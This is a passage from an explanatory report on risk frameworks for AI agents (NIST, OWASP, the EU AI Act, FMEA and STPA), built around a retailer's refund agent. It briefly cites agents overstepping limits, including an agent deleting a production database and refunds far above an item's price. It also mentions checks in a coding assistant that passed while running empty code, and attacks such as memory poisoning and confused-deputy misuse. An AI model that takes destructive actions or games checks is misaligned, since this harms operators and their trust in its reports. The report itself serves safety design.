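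On 27 October, NIST followed this with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, its access should be minimal and temporary, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, because NIST considers that "guardrails alone are insufficient". For example, in a confused-deputy attack, someone without permissions gets a program to use its own on their behalf. To stop one, a company needs several of the principles together, including access decisions that are always the same for the same request. NIST acknowledges that current technology cannot fully satisfy all ten.

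NIST has not yet produced an equivalent set of security controls. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for computer systems. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a selection from this catalogue, adapted to a particular use. On 20 October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), still listed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases, and the only draft it offered was an outline for predictive AI. The page's title says "super intelligence" because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", not because the project's subject has changed.

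In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside the limits their operators set. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover model training and evaluation at AI developers. A retailer could use some of them, such as confirming that an incident is contained before letting agents resume work.

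### Threat catalogues

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, lists ten kinds of risk. Several involve an attacker, who might plant false information in an agent's memory or forge messages between agents. Others can also happen without an attacker.

Tool misuse means that an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. A $440 refund for a $40 kettle is an example, since the agent is supposed to issue refunds. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) gives ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse. The OWASP list also includes cascading failures, such as the one that began with the intake agent's $100 kettle. The retailer could use these entries to write its own list by asking how an agent could misuse each tool and what would happen if the message in each handoff were wrong.

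The same document introduces a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic describes as granting only the autonomy an agent needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. A credential limited to $100 refunds satisfies least privilege, but the agent may still decide which late returns deserve an exception. Under least agency, the retailer would ask whether the agent needs to make that decision, and could move it into code. OWASP warned of "excessive agency" in its earlier list for applications built on language models, and divided it into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

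A risk catalogue can lead companies to the wrong remedy if it mislabels an incident. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives the Replit deletion as its example of a rogue agent. TechRepublic defines rogue agents as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. Neither Lemkin nor Replit described an attack, and the agent used a credential that Replit had given it, so the case fits tool misuse at least as well. A company that fears a rogue agent may look for signs of deception in the model rather than separate its databases, as it would if it saw the problem as an over-privileged tool.

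Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, published its own taxonomy of failures in 2025. It classifies each failure as a security or safety problem, and as new to agents or already known from other AI systems. The second distinction can save effort because a company may already have controls for the known failures. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's list refers to an earlier OWASP document, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The retailer cannot learn from either catalogue how likely each failure is in its own system.

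### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main technical duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, in education, and in judging whether people qualify for credit. Three of the Act's articles are most relevant to agents.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The company must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. This order is close to the hierarchy of controls, and it means a warning in the manual is not enough where a design change would work.

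Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to stop the system and to disregard or reverse its output, and they should be aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and security, and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Backups and fail-safe plans can help achieve this resilience.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

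A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but customers would still have to know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. If the retailer let the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent could be judging their creditworthiness, and the three articles could apply. The retailer should check its legal position whenever it gives the agent a new job, even if the software hardly changes.

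### How far one company's controls reach

Most of these frameworks are written for an organisation that controls its own system. Reid and colleagues also ask who can apply a control once other organisations' agents are involved. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trusting another agent | Who can apply controls |
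|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent | The organisation knows where the agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared agreement or a platform's terms | The agreement or platform vouches for it | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared body for the rest |
| Open environments | No central authority, only voluntary standards | Verification, if there is any | Each organisation for its own agents, otherwise only collective action |

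The retailer's four agents belong to the first tier. If the intake agent's summaries cause trouble, the retailer can impose a schema, change the model or give the refund agent access to the original order. If the manufacturer then sets up an agent to receive claims, and the two companies agree on rules for exchanging them, the retailer can propose a schema to the manufacturer but can't impose one. It also has no right to read the manufacturer's logs, so if a bill goes wrong, each company may hold only part of the record needed to explain why.

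A customer might also have her own shopping agent write to the retailer. The retailer doesn't know what model that agent uses, what instructions it has or whether it remembers earlier promises. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly place a customer-service system in the first tier because they assume a person is writing. They also say an organisation moves between tiers by choosing where to operate, but here the customer makes the choice and the retailer may not notice.

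Each tier adds to the risks of the one before and leaves the retailer with less influence. The controls that remain most effective are those on the retailer's own systems. A cap in its payment system applies whether a request came from a person, the manufacturer's agent or an unknown program, while an instruction in its prompt has no effect on anyone else's model.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

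Risk frameworks call for companies to identify hazards but often don't specify a method. One such method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the mid-twentieth century. They list a system's parts and ask how each could fail, what the effect would be, and how anyone would notice. They then commonly score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. The scores below are illustrative.

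| Part and failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes the order total for the kettle's price | 3 | 7 | 7 | 147 |
| Payment connection loses a confirmation, so the customer gets two refunds | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Credential lets the agent delete the customer table | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

The method makes people look at parts they might otherwise ignore, such as the payment connection. But a scale from 1 to 10 cannot represent such a large difference in losses, so multiplying the scores ranks the deletion last, even though it carries far more risk than the wrong refunds. In 2019, American and German car-industry bodies replaced this multiplication in their joint handbook with priority tables that give severity the most weight. The retailer could do the same, or use estimated losses in dollars.

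FMEA also works less well for a model than for a pump, because an engineer can list most of the ways a pump fails, but a model can make tool calls that nobody anticipated. FMEA is more useful for the parts around the model, whose failures are easier to list.

### STPA and losses in which no part has failed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses that analysts want to prevent instead of from a system's parts. The analysts define these losses, diagram who or what controls each process, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation. They then work out how each unsafe action could happen.

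For the refund agent, one control action is issuing a refund. STPA gives four ways in which an action can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | The customer returns the kettle and never gets her money |
| The controller takes it when it causes harm | The customer's bank has already returned her money |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before it has arranged the return |
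| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Refunds for a recalled kettle stop when half the owners have received them |

The bank example shows why the method is useful. A customer complains about a cracked $40 kettle, waits five days for an answer, and asks her bank to reverse the card payment. The bank returns $40 and notifies the retailer's accounts department. The next day the agent gets to her original message, reads the order correctly and requests a $40 refund. The policy check finds that the order is hers, the amount is within the limit and the refund log is empty, so it allows the call, and the payment system refunds her a second time.

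The retailer has now lost an extra $40, although the model, the check, the payment system and the bank all worked as intended. An engineer who examined each part separately might find nothing wrong. STPA leads the engineer to ask what information the policy check had, and so to find that the refund log doesn't include reversals by banks. The engineer can fix this by having the check read the accounts department's records of disputed payments before it allows a refund.

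Princeton University points to ISO/PAS 21448, a car-safety standard for hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. It recommends such standards because it believes NIST's SP 800-53 and AI Risk Management Framework do not fully cover risks from unreliable behaviour when no attacker is involved.

STPA doesn't produce likelihoods, so it can't rank what it finds. It also depends on what the analysts know, such as that banks can reverse payments. STPA and FMEA overlap, and a retailer with little time could use STPA for the actions that spend money or delete data and FMEA for the systems those actions pass through.

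### A risk register for the refund agent

A risk register collects the results in one table. The first two rows describe the agent before the retailer added its structural controls, using likelihoods and losses from the report's running example.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Advisory control | Structural control | Test of the structural control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
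| Agent refunds the wrong amount | 1 case in 200 | $40 on average | Prompt: refund only the faulty item | Policy check caps the refund at the item's price | Request $100 for the $40 kettle and expect a refusal | Agent names the wrong item |
| Agent deletes the customer table | 1 case in 100,000 | $500,000 | Prompt: never delete records | Credential without deletion rights; separate backups | Attempt a deletion in a test copy; restore a backup | Agent finds another program's credential |
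| Agent refunds a payment that the bank has reversed | Unknown | Price of the item | Prompt: ask whether the bank has paid | Policy check reads the dispute records | Enter a dispute for a test order and request a refund | Bank has not yet reported the dispute |
| Agent reveals one customer's data to another | Unknown | High and irreversible | Prompt: discuss only this customer's orders | Lookups limited to the logged-in customer | Request another customer's order | Someone has stolen the customer's login |
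| Agent decides identical late returns differently | Up to half of such cases | A lost customer or an unjustified refund | Returns policy in the prompt | 60-day rule in code | Run the same case 30 times | Model puts the message in the wrong category |

At 10,000 cases a day, the 50 wrong refunds cost $2,000 a day, while deletions cost an average of $50,000 a day. The retailer should address the deletion risk first, especially since changing a credential takes little work. It should also mark which figures it has measured, because it can count wrong refunds in last month's records but is probably guessing the deletion rate.

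The column for remaining risk keeps the retailer from treating a hazard as closed once it has a control. Suppose nine in ten wrong refunds exceed the price of the item the agent names. The cap stops those and leaves five wrong refunds a day, which lose about $200 a day at the same average loss. The support manager might accept that and watch the total. If she owns the row, her name and the date of the last test belong beside it. The database administrator would own the deletion row, because the support manager can't change the credential.

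Reid and colleagues call tests of controls "assurance activities" and keep them separate from the controls. For severe hazards, the retailer should estimate the remaining risk without counting the controls in the advisory column. The prompt may well prevent some deletions, but it is hard to show how many.

### Enforced limits and documents

The table compares what the frameworks require with the kind of limit that would stop a wrong tool call.

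| Framework | Legal force | Closest it comes to requiring an enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | The company chooses how to treat each risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | The company must justify leaving out a reference control |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Restricted tools and access; human approval at significant checkpoints |
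| NIST's identity principles | Voluntary | Access decisions separate from the model's choices; a log the agent cannot alter |
| OWASP's agentic list | Voluntary | Least privilege and limited autonomy |
| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 | Risk reduction by design where feasible; a way to stop the system |

NIST's identity principles and Singapore's framework come closest to describing structural controls for agents, but both are voluntary. The AI Act is binding, but it states most of its requirements as outcomes to achieve, with qualifications such as "technically feasible". Most suppliers of systems for the listed high-risk uses will also assess their own compliance, largely by preparing technical documents.

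Documents can show who was responsible for a control, but they are weak evidence that it works. An auditor who only counted the checks in Wu's assistant would have accepted the 67 that ran empty code. Introducing a deliberate fault would have revealed the problem.

It is unknown whether adopting any of these frameworks reduces incidents. Comparing incident counts between companies that adopted a framework early and those that did not would be misleading, because early adopters may be more careful anyway and may record more incidents because they look for them. Incident collections cannot answer the question either, because they leave out the runs that went well. NIST (2026), in a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, describes repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Princeton University proposes a reporting system like aviation's, in which crews can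 report errors anonymously. Such a system would help companies learn how agents fail, but not how often.

There is a good case for leaving the choice of controls to companies. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe any because the same failure can justify different controls in different deployments. A wrong answer from an agent that searches a staff handbook may only need correcting, while the same kind of mistake in a refund costs money. Fixed rules also become outdated quickly, and Singapore revised its framework after four months. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) likewise leaves each organisation to assess threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact before adopting its measures.

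That approach assumes that the organisation is able to make the assessment. A small company like PocketOS may connect a coding agent without consulting any framework, and its hosting company's default settings then matter more than its own governance. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions now protects every customer, including those unfamiliar with NIST's guidance. For a few hazards of this kind, where the damage is severe and the control is easy to implement, a fixed requirement on suppliers would probably protect customers better than flexible guidance would.

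Princeton University recommends IEC 61508, a standard for safety systems in industrial equipment, as a model. The standard sets stricter targets for the probability of failure where the consequences are worse, and leaves much of the design to engineers. A regulator could set such a target for agents that can delete customer records, and a retailer could meet it by removing its agent's deletion rights rather than trying to prove that its model is reliable.
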